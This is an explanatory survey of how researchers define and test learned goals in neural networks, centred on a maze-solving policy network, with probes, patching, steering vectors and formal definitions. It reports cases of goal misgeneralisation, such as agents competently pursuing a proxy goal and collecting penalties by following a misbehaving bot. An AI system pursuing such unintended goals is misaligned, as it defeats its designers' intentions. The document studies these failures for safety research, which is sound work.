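# Operationalising learned goals in neural networks: definitions, falsification tests, and measures of strength, specificity and independence

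## What a learned goal is and why it needs a test

A learned goal is a goal that a neural network acquired during training, as opposed to one that a programmer wrote into its code or a user wrote into its prompt. The term is used mostly in discussions of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and is adjusted in many small steps to make the rewarded actions more likely. The designer chooses the reward but does not directly choose the goal, because training reinforces whatever computation inside the network produces the rewarded behaviour. Researchers who say that a network "has goals" may mean that it contains a shard, which is a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts, or a mesa-objective, which is an objective that the network itself searches for ways to achieve. Both are claims about what training produced inside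 the network, and either could be false.

A description of a network's learned goal can be wrong because different goals can earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the network had learned something closer to "go right". But "go to the wall at the end" also fitted these runs, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

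### Goal misgeneralisation

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot capably and collected one penalty after another. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one scored far below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent a better model of how its world works should reduce incompetence but can make goal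 misgeneralisation worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it. An agent that misgeneralises may have a correct reward but scores badly on it once the situation changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both faults.

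Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition, which compares how probable the record of one run is under two kinds of explanation. An "agent" acts to maximise some reward function, while a "device" follows a rule with no reward function behind it. Each probability is an average, taken over many candidate reward functions for the agent and many candidate rules for the device. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation is still the more probable. They tried this in a small gridworld, scoring each run by its negative log-probability, so that lower means more probable. A run that headed competently for the wrong square scored 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. A run that lost its competence when the starting point moved scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. The method separates the two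 cases, but the team concede that it is hard to say which reward functions to include, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. For goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They accept that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and they do not require any internal representation of a goal. This makes the definition easy to apply without examining the network's internals, but a proven case of goal misgeneralisation does not show what, if anything, inside the network corresponds to the goal.

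The training set-up often doesn't determine which goal a network learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal that mostly calls for the same behaviour in training. An environment is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so training there never counts against the proxy.

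Suppose a fraction α of the training environments distinguish the two goals, and scale the total reward in each environment to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing environment and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum by some small margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, the agent's loss is within that margin, so it counts as well trained.

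The α needed in practice varies. In a maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, standard training misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels distinguished between the goals. In a variant with the cheese on a dish, 1% was enough.

Knowing the type of network does not help much either in predicting which goal it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained convolutional networks on pictures of mazes with the same algorithm, but found that shape generally outweighed colour. Differences in the mazes and objects may explain the reversal, but nobody could have predicted either result from the reward.

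Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, then let each choose between objects in 276 pairings. The choices were orderly enough that one score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Features of the first goal still attracted agents to some extent after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded those features. Developers also train frontier AI systems in several stages, some of which they intend to shape values, so the last reward a system received may be a poor guide to its goals.

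The same gap appears in debates about more advanced systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists rival accounts of what might motivate a powerful AI, from a collection of context-dependent habits to an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and notes that reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour each of them produces. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concludes that near-identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment.

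### The maze network

Most of the methods that bear on this question have been tried on one network, which steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the network, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), by a team under Alex Turner, analysed its internals. It is tiny by current standards, but it makes a good running example because behaviour, probes and edits to the internals can all be shown on the same system.

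The mazes sit on a 25 × 25 grid, but the accessible part can be as small as 3 × 3, and walls fill the rest. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region, and reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory of earlier steps. It was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese reliably. In the test that followed, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

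Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks with cheese regions of different sizes. The agent trained with the cheese always in the exact corner went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with larger regions were better at reaching cheese in arbitrary places. The 5 × 5 network falls in between. Going to the exact corner would often have missed the cheese by a few squares in training, so pure corner-seeking cannot explain the network's reliable success there. The rule "go to the top right, then to the cheese once it is close" could explain it.

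Some vocabulary is easiest to pick up from this network:

- The **policy** is the mapping from what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Here it takes an image and returns five probabilities, and the program draws one action from them, so the same image can lead to different moves on different runs.
- A **weight** is one of the numbers that training adjusts. After training it stays the same, whatever maze the mouse is in.
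- An **activation** is a number that the network computes on the way from the image to the action probabilities. It can change with every new image.
- A **channel**, in a convolutional network, is one grid of activations that come from the same filter at every position. The grid keeps the rough layout of the image, so a high value in its lower left reflects something in the lower left of the maze. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 × 16, which makes 32,768 activations.

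### The decision square

The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. Researchers can therefore look at the decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

At a decision square, the mouse sometimes turns towards the cheese and sometimes continues towards the corner where the cheese was during training. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and excluded those with no decision square or with the cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It therefore doesn't only seek the corner, and it reaches the intended goal more often than readers might expect from the term "misgeneralisation".

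In some mazes, though, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and they admitted in a forum post that they had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. The post, which preceded the paper of the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

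Now consider what a single run can tell an observer. Suppose the route from the start to the corner takes twenty steps, and the cheese lies on that route at step fourteen. The mouse walks fourteen steps, reaches the cheese, and the episode ends. An agent with the goal "go to the cheese" would make exactly those moves. So would an agent with the goal "go to the corner", because at each of the fourteen squares the next step towards the corner is also the next step towards the cheese. If the two agents are equally reliable walkers, then

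P(run | cheese goal) / P(run | corner goal) = 1,

and an observer who thought the two goals equally likely beforehand should think so afterwards. A hundred more mazes of this kind would leave the ratio at 1.

Moving the cheese into a side passage that branches off at step nine makes the junction a decision square. A run that ends at the cheese is then evidence for the cheese goal. But each run is only one sample from the policy's action probabilities, so it can't reliably distinguish a policy that takes the side passage 60% of the time from one that takes it 99% of the time. The mouse's choice at one junction also may not match its choices elsewhere. In one of the mazes that the team published, the mouse heads for the corner from a square only three tiles north of the cheese. The team therefore placed the mouse on every free square in turn and read off the action probabilities, rather than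 relying on watching runs.

### Ways of looking inside

More mazes and better-chosen ones rule out more candidate goals, but behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Researchers therefore also work directly on the network's activations.

A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to bet on whether linear probes halfway through the maze network could recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy, before he published the results. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the policy uses it.

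**Patching**, or resampling, addresses that question. The researcher runs the network on one maze, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another maze, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If it changes when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze, but not when the cheese is in the same place, the effect of those activations probably depends on the cheese's location rather than the walls.

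**Ablation** means removing or neutralising an internal part to see what depends on it, for instance by setting every activation in one channel to zero. A change in behaviour shows that the part was doing something. If behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since another part may do the same job.

A **steering vector** is a fixed pattern that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behaviour. The team's forum post explains it with a toy network that has two activations. They are (1, 3) when the image contains cheese and (0, 2) when it doesn't. The difference, (1, 1), is a "cheese vector", which researchers can subtract from the activations as the mouse moves about. In the real network the vector has 32,768 entries, and the team computed it once per maze, with the mouse on its starting square.

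### Strength, specificity and independence

Suppose these methods find something that looks like a cheese goal. Its strength is how much it affects behaviour, alone or against rival goals such as the corner. Its specificity is the degree to which the goal, or an edit to it, is limited to one target, one set of circumstances and one effect. Its independence is how far researchers can change it without changing another goal or the network's general abilities.

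A safety researcher wants all three because they hope to find a bad goal and do something about it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, suggests that if people can identify a model's goal, they may be able to monitor for goal misgeneralisation and correct it. A monitor is of little use if it tracks a goal too weak to alter any action, or if it also responds to harmless things. A correction should stop the mouse from seeking the corner without leaving it unable to find its way through a maze. TurnTrout also asked the forecasters whether one could change where the agent was trying to go without affecting its general maze-solving. One of them gave this about a 12% chance, for any edit less trivial than changing where the network perceives the cheese.

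## Choosing a definition that network data can test

Before researchers can measure how strong or how specific a cheese goal is, they have to decide what would count as one. The literature offers four main kinds of definition:

- A predictive definition attributes a goal to a system if the goal helps to predict what the system does.
- A search-based definition requires an objective inside the system and a process that searches for ways to achieve it.
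- A target-based definition requires only that the system represent a target internally and use that representation when it chooses actions.
- The shard definition requires a computation that past rewards built up and that steers behaviour in certain contexts.

These definitions call for different data, and the same network can satisfy one of them and fail another.

### Goals as useful predictions

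The predictive definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the "physical stance", we instead predict behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever it is made of.

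Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into the comparison of "agent" and "device" explanations that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralisation. If M_g is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent explanations, and M_d the average under the device explanations, an observer who starts with even odds should conclude that

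P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In their test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each of which is a candidate goal. The candidate devices react only to their own last move and the kind of cell in front of them, which makes 24 situations and about 10^14 possible deterministic rules. The calculation averages over possible error rates, so the observer doesn't need to know how competent the agent is. The result still depends on the choice of candidates and their starting weights.

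In one of Dennett's examples, a falling stone follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system, can play at a high level without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A purely reactive network can therefore have a goal in the predictive sense.

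*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between agent and device. Its measure compares how well two hypotheses predict a policy's actions. One is that the policy is optimising a given utility function, and the other is that it acts at random. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and so does any policy whose actions cannot affect the utility in question. A policy that always takes the one best action gets the maximum score, as does a policy that always takes the worst one, because the utility function predicts its actions just as well.

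A system that has a goal can still score zero on this measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that seeks cheese looks the same as one that wanders. The measure gives both mice zero, which is the highest score any mouse could get there. A test of this kind is informative only if pursuing the goal would change what the system does.

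To apply a predictive definition, researchers need the policy's action probabilities (or many recorded runs), a model of the environment, and a list of candidate utility functions. Because the definition doesn't use the network's internals, they can apply it to systems whose internals are inaccessible, but they can't learn from a high score where to look for the goal or what to change.

### Objectives inside a search

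*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by what happens inside it. An optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. The paper's standard counterexample is a bottle cap. Somebody optimised its design to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

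"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimiser as a trained network that is itself an optimiser. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between its options, and only systems that search have one. The mesa-objective is easy to confuse with two other objectives. The base objective is the criterion that the training process used, such as expected reward. The behavioural objective is the reward function that an observer would recover by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from the network's actions to the reward function they maximise. Everything has a behavioural objective, including a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave exactly as a bottle cap behaves.

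Evidence for a mesa-objective therefore has to come from the network's internals. Researchers would need to find representations of several candidate actions or plans, a score for each that depends on the supposed objective, and a choice that depends on those scores. This is easiest when engineers built the search into the network. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, which searches a tree of possible future states to estimate the value of each action. The parts of a learned search would be unlabelled, and the search might not resemble a tree.

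The definition is demanding and may exclude systems that matter. If the AlphaGo policy network is just a very good set of reactions, it has no mesa-objective, even though it would still beat a human opponent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure for coherent objectives, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Failing to find search in a network therefore gives little reassurance about how the network will behave.

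### Targets that guide action

Work on the maze network supports the target-based definition most directly. Mini and colleagues visually inspected the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that track the cheese, with high activations at its position. They then replaced those channels' activations with activations from other mazes. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

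The cheese counts as a target because, when researchers change its represented position, the mouse tends to head for the new position. Using a representation of something isn't enough to make it a target. The network must also represent the walls in some way, since it finds its way between them, but nobody would call the walls its goal. A claim that something is a target should therefore include the direction in which behaviour will move when the representation changes. To test the claim, researchers need activations from many inputs and the ability to edit them, but they don't have to show that the network compares alternatives.

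### The shard definition, clause by clause

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) about Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's essay of the same name, describes shards as contextually activated influences on decision-making that were formed by reinforcement events. In Pope and Turner's example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend, and this creates a lasting influence on similar decisions. In a reference entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 similarly define shards, in both brains and artificial networks, as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". Each part of this definition requires different evidence.

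A shard should be *contextually activated*, meaning active in some circumstances and not in others, so a researcher has to specify which. Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese using three distances in the maze. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for walking distance. A planner that used only walking distance would ignore straight-line distance, so this looks more like a tendency triggered by seeing cheese nearby. The 11-point improvement is modest and leaves many of the mouse's choices unexplained.

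The definition calls shards *computations*, meaning things the network does as it processes an input, so a pattern in behaviour isn't enough to identify one. It doesn't say how separate shards must be from each other. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, a blog post, interprets shards as loosely coupled, relatively independent subnetworks that each implement a rewarded behaviour. It also describes two ways this could be false. All the network's circuits might be so entangled that each reward slightly adjusts everything, which the post calls "one-big-circuit". Or the separate parts might be "perceptual shards", which each offer an interpretation of the situation instead of pushing for an action. The post finds mixed evidence, since circuits in an image-recognition network appeared tightly intertwined, while language models seemed to contain more separable ones. Separability is best treated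 as a further claim to test, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

The claim that a shard *steers behaviour* is causal, so testing it calls for edits to the network's internals. A shard can influence a decision without determining it, for example when a stronger shard favours a different move. An edit may therefore shift the probabilities of the mouse's moves without changing which move is most likely, and researchers who record only that move will miss the effect.

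*Formed by reinforcement.* According to Udell and Noosphere89, a circuit whose activity leads to reinforcement becomes more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. This is a claim about the network's past, so researchers can't confirm it from the finished network alone. They would need copies saved during training, or a definition in terms of how the weights changed.

None of these clauses requires a shard to aim at anything. A twitch that was rewarded whenever a light came on could be a shard, since it is contextual, affects behaviour, and came from reinforcement. To call a shard a goal in the usual sense, we also need to say what it steers towards.

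### The same four cases under each definition

Four simple cases make the differences easier to see. The first is a small network that has learned by reinforcement to turn on the heating below 20°C, like a thermostat. The second is a random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability, whatever it observes. The third is a planner that lists the possible routes through a maze, scores each against an objective that a programmer wrote, and follows the best one. The fourth is the maze network.

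| Case | Predictive | Search-based | Target-based | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thermostat rule | Borderline or yes, depending on the measure | No | Arguable | Yes, on a loose reading |
| Random policy | No | No | No | No |
| Planner with a written objective | Yes, if it plans well | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maze network | Partly | Unknown | Yes for the cheese | Probably for the cheese |

The thermostat gets different results even under the two predictive approaches. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. But if its rule always picks the one best action for keeping the room at 20°C, it would get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Under the target-based definition, whether the thermostat has a goal depends on whether a threshold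 fixed in a single weight counts as a representation. If a user could enter the desired temperature, some activation would encode it and researchers could edit that activation, but the target wouldn't be a learned goal because the user would have supplied it.

The planner clearly has a goal under three of the definitions, though not a learned one, and it fails the shard definition only because of its history. Whether it meets the predictive definition also depends on whether its map is accurate. If the map is badly wrong, the planner may pursue its objective with perfect consistency and still look aimless to an observer who assumes it knows the maze.

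The random policy has no goal under any of the definitions, even if a probe can find the position of the cheese in its activations.

The maze network partly meets the predictive definition, because cheese-seeking alone predicts many of its choices but not all. The experiments with the cheese channels don't show whether the network searches, because a fixed rule that reads the cheese's position and a search that uses that position to score routes could respond to the edits in the same way.

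### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers know an unusual amount about the maze network's internals. For many systems, only behaviour is available, and behaviour alone can establish little about a system's goals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in their 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning that many reward functions fit any one policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so predicts nothing.

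There are less trivial cases. Suppose the mouse's policy is optimal for some reward R. Choose any number Φ(s) for each square s. Now add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the mouse moves from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, the total depends only on where the mouse started, so the best policy for R is also the best policy for the new reward. Φ could be high near the top-right corner, for instance. The new reward would then pay the mouse for approaching the corner and charge it for leaving, and someone reading the formula might conclude that the mouse was fond of corners.

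This kind of ambiguity is harmless for prediction, because the two rewards recommend the same moves even when the maze changes. Ambiguity becomes dangerous when two rewards agree only in the observed situations, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

Knowing the goal wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer can see the utility that a system maximises, and derive how far its behaviour in a new environment is still open. Their main results rest on several further assumptions:

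- The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The system is "grounded", which means that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment.
- The observer has data on all those decisions, so the system must have tried each of them.

What the observer doesn't know is the rest of the model, including what the system expects when something in the environment changes.

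Their running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The new patients all take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the system prefer for them?

If everyone in the training population took treatment A, 40% of them would both have that blood pressure and do well. With treatment B, the figure would be 20%. The known part of the comparison therefore favours A by 0.2. The other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how they would respond once the drug fixed it. A could be better for all of them or worse for all of them. In the system's model, the advantage of A over B could be anywhere from

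0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training data exactly. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. A system would have behaved the same way in training with either model.

In this simple setting, an observer can rule out a treatment only if the known difference is larger than the unseen share of cases. The same arithmetic applies to the maze, where the cheese was never outside the top-right region in training. For every other position, the unseen share is therefore 100%, and behaviour in training cannot rule anything out.

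Bellot and colleagues also vary the assumptions. Data from more environments can narrow the range. If the system learns that the environment has changed but not how, no decision can be ruled out. If its model of the training environment is slightly wrong, the range widens. With errors of up to 0.1 by a standard measure of distance, it grows from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.55 and 0.88.

The most important variation for learned goals doesn't assume that the observer knows the system's utility. Suppose the medical system has learned to pursue a proxy for the patient's health. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the range is the full −1 to 1. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the range is −0.64 to 0.82, so the observer still can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

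These are worst-case results. They allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived, and do not take into account what is known about the models that training tends to produce. Real networks seem to be more regular. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices between objects from a single score per object, which would hardly be possible if the agents were using all the freedom that the mathematics allows. The bounds show what behaviour can prove without further assumptions, and they give a good reason to examine the networks' internals.

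### Goal or belief?

Looking inside brings its own difficulty, because an action depends on what a system is pursuing and also on how it takes the world to be. Suppose that a mouse at a decision square gives probability p to there being cheese down the side passage. It values the cheese at v and the corner at c. If it maximises expected utility, it turns towards the cheese when

p × v > c.

With p = 1, v = 3 and c = 2, the mouse goes for the cheese. An edit then sends it to the corner. The edit may have lowered v to 1.5, so that the mouse cares less about cheese, or it may have lowered p to 0.5, so that the mouse is less sure that the cheese is there. Either change would lead to the same choice at this junction.

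This problem arises in the maze network. Mini and colleagues describe the cheese channels as goal representations. But they also say that, after resampling, the network behaves as if the cheese were at the other location, and that subtracting the cheese vector often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving cheese at a given place. Those two statements describe a changed belief. The channels can represent both a goal and a belief if "goal" means the place the mouse is heading for. But the mouse may well head towards the cheese rather than away from it because of the later weights that turn these activations into moves, and the edits don't change those weights.

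Two of their results support the belief reading. When they copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was close to the training region, the mouse went to the false location. When the cheese in the other maze was far from that region, the mouse ignored it, much as it often ignores real cheese. The edit changed where the cheese seemed to be but not the trade-off between cheese and corner. They also found that adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of cheese-seeking moves. Adding it should have made those moves more likely if the vector encoded a desire for cheese, but not necessarily if it encoded the presence of cheese, which the network had already detected. This is weaker evidence, since the network's response to a desire signal might also have reached its limit.

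A belief edit can still be good evidence that a goal exists. If the mouse heads for wherever the channels represent the cheese as being, something in the network is directing it towards cheese. But the edit doesn't locate or change whatever is directing it. This matters when trying to correct a bad goal, because a system that has only lost track of its target may start pursuing it again once it finds it.

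Better evidence would come from a network that uses the same information for more than one purpose. Researchers could train a mouse that receives, along with the image, a signal to either reach the cheese or avoid it. An edit to the represented location should then misdirect the mouse in both modes. An edit to the goal of reaching cheese should change its behaviour in the first mode but leave it able to avoid the cheese in the second. Researchers can't run this test on the existing maze network, because it uses the cheese's position for only one purpose.

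They could also vary the length of the detour the mouse must take. If an edit has weakened the goal, the mouse should accept only shorter detours, but it should still go to the right place when it goes for the cheese. If an edit has moved the represented location, the mouse should accept the same detours as before, but go to the wrong place. If a probe on later layers still detects the true location of the cheese after the edit and the mouse ignores it, the belief reading becomes less likely, though a probe can also pick up information that the policy never uses.

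In a further test, researchers could give an agent with memory a false cheese location once and let it walk to the empty square. Seeing no cheese there should correct a false belief but leave a changed goal in place. The maze network has no memory of earlier steps, and the team reapplied their edits at every step, so it had no chance to correct a false belief.

The network may also have no separate p and v. Training rewarded good moves, and a single quantity that mixes "cheese is there" with "go there" would produce them just as well. The question of whether an edit changed a goal or a belief would then have no answer for this network, though it could have one for a system that has to use the same facts to pursue different goals.

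### Inner causes or useful descriptions?

Some researchers doubt that goals can be found inside a network at all. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measure of it shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system.

Their best argument is that experiments cannot settle how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in less than a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Every experiment leaves some of these descriptions equally well supported, and someone can always add a further condition. This is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the one true goal, but not on Dennett's account, which allows several descriptions to be equally good if each predicts well.

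They add that a goal may not lie entirely within the system. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may register only that it is looking for something yellow. An observer calls its goal "cheese" because the yellow things in its environment are cheese, which examining the mouse alone would not show. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells in mice that track progress through a task, and they argue that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

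Their own experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that a goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable from a network's internals. But the units in a network's hidden layers can usually swap places without changing what the network computes, which makes raw weights hard to compare across networks. A probe trained to find one code shared by 1,000 networks may fail even if each network has a legible code of its own. Mini and colleagues instead looked for the code of a single network, by observing its activations and then intervening.

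That ability to intervene is the best argument on the other side, since a description of behaviour, however useful, gives researchers nothing to edit. Two networks can behave identically throughout training and then differently in the same new maze. They receive the same images, so the difference must be internal, and it existed before anyone had seen the differing behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that once training ends, a network's actions depend only on what is inside it and no longer on its training objective. If researchers can find the relevant part, edit it, and correctly predict what the network will do next, they have learned something about a cause.

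Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents. These simulations would cover more situations but still provide only behavioural data, so the limits that Bellot and colleagues derived apply to them too.

When researchers can inspect and edit a network's internals, it seems better to treat a goal as an internal cause, because that definition makes testable predictions about what the edits will do. The objections still limit what a researcher can claim. "This network wants cheese" is too strong. A researcher could instead say "In these mazes, this part of the network directs the mouse to the cheese and not to the corner", which specifies the alternative that the experiment ruled out and leaves the others open.

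### A working definition

The definition below puts together elements from all four approaches. It is a synthesis of the sources and not an agreed standard. A network has a learned goal if the following four conditions hold:

1. **Content.** The claim names a target, which may be an object, a place or an outcome. It also names the nearest rival targets, and describes situations in which pursuing the rivals would call for different actions.
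2. **Origin in training.** Training produced the computation that pursues the target. No programmer wrote it, and the target doesn't come from the prompt or from some other instruction at the time of use.
3. **Circumstances of activation.** The claim says in which circumstances the computation is active. Outside them, it is inactive or much weaker.
4. **Causal effect on action.** In those circumstances, changing the internal state that carries the target shifts the action probabilities in the direction that the content predicts. Comparable changes that leave the target alone have much less effect.

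The evidence for the maze network's cheese goal is fairly good. The goal's content is clear enough to distinguish it from the corner goal, though moving the cheese can't show whether the target is cheese or whatever visible features mark it. Its origin is inferred from the reward, because nobody has traced how the cheese channels formed. Distances in the maze partly account for when the goal is active, and the resampling experiment supports the causal claim. The corner goal has good behavioural support, but the team did not identify a set of channels for it, as they did with the eleven for cheese.

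The definition doesn't require search, so it can apply to a network that merely reacts. It also doesn't require the network to pursue the target well, or the computation to be separable from the rest of the network. Edits that change only the network's representation of where the target is count as evidence under this definition. Showing that an edit changed the goal itself requires the further tests that separate goals from beliefs.

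## Defining a goal by training history and weights

To apply the last clause of the shard definition, researchers need a record of training and must decide which reinforcement events count as similar. Two networks could have identical weights even if thousands of similar rewards had trained one to seek cheese and the other had reached those weights by accident.

Jacob Drori suggests how to use such a record in a short post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025). He admits that his choices are somewhat arbitrary, and says that he made them to get quickly to something he could turn into code. For "computation" he substitutes a direction in parameter space. If a network has n weights, its current state is a point in a space with n axes, and a direction is a recipe for changing all the weights at once in fixed proportions. For "similar reinforcement events" he substitutes similar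 updates, meaning the changes that reinforcement learning makes to the weights. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning and record each update.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the recorded updates.
3. Call each of the autoencoder's decoder vectors a shard.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each input as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train them on activations. Here the input would be an update Δθ, and the autoencoder would approximate the update at step t as

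Δθ_t ≈ f₁(t)d₁ + f₂(t)d₂ + … + f_m(t)d_m.

The decoder vectors d₁ to d_m form a dictionary shared by all updates. The encoder computes the coefficients f for each update, and training pushes most of them to zero while keeping the sum close to the original update.

Suppose a network has only three weights, and four of its updates are (2, 0, 2), (3, 0, 3), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2). Weighted sums of two decoder vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), reproduce all four. The last update uses both vectors, so it belongs to two clusters. Drori wants to allow this overlap, which ordinary clustering rules out because it puts each item in a single group.

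The post stops at the decoder vectors, but simple addition would connect them to the finished network. The updates add up to the whole change that training made, so

θ_end − θ_start ≈ F₁d₁ + F₂d₂ + … + F_m d_m,

where F₁ is the sum of f₁(t) over all the steps. A researcher could subtract F₁d₁ from the final weights and see whether the mouse loses interest in cheese. The result would need careful reading, because the reconstruction errors add up too, and because later updates built on a network that already contained d₁.

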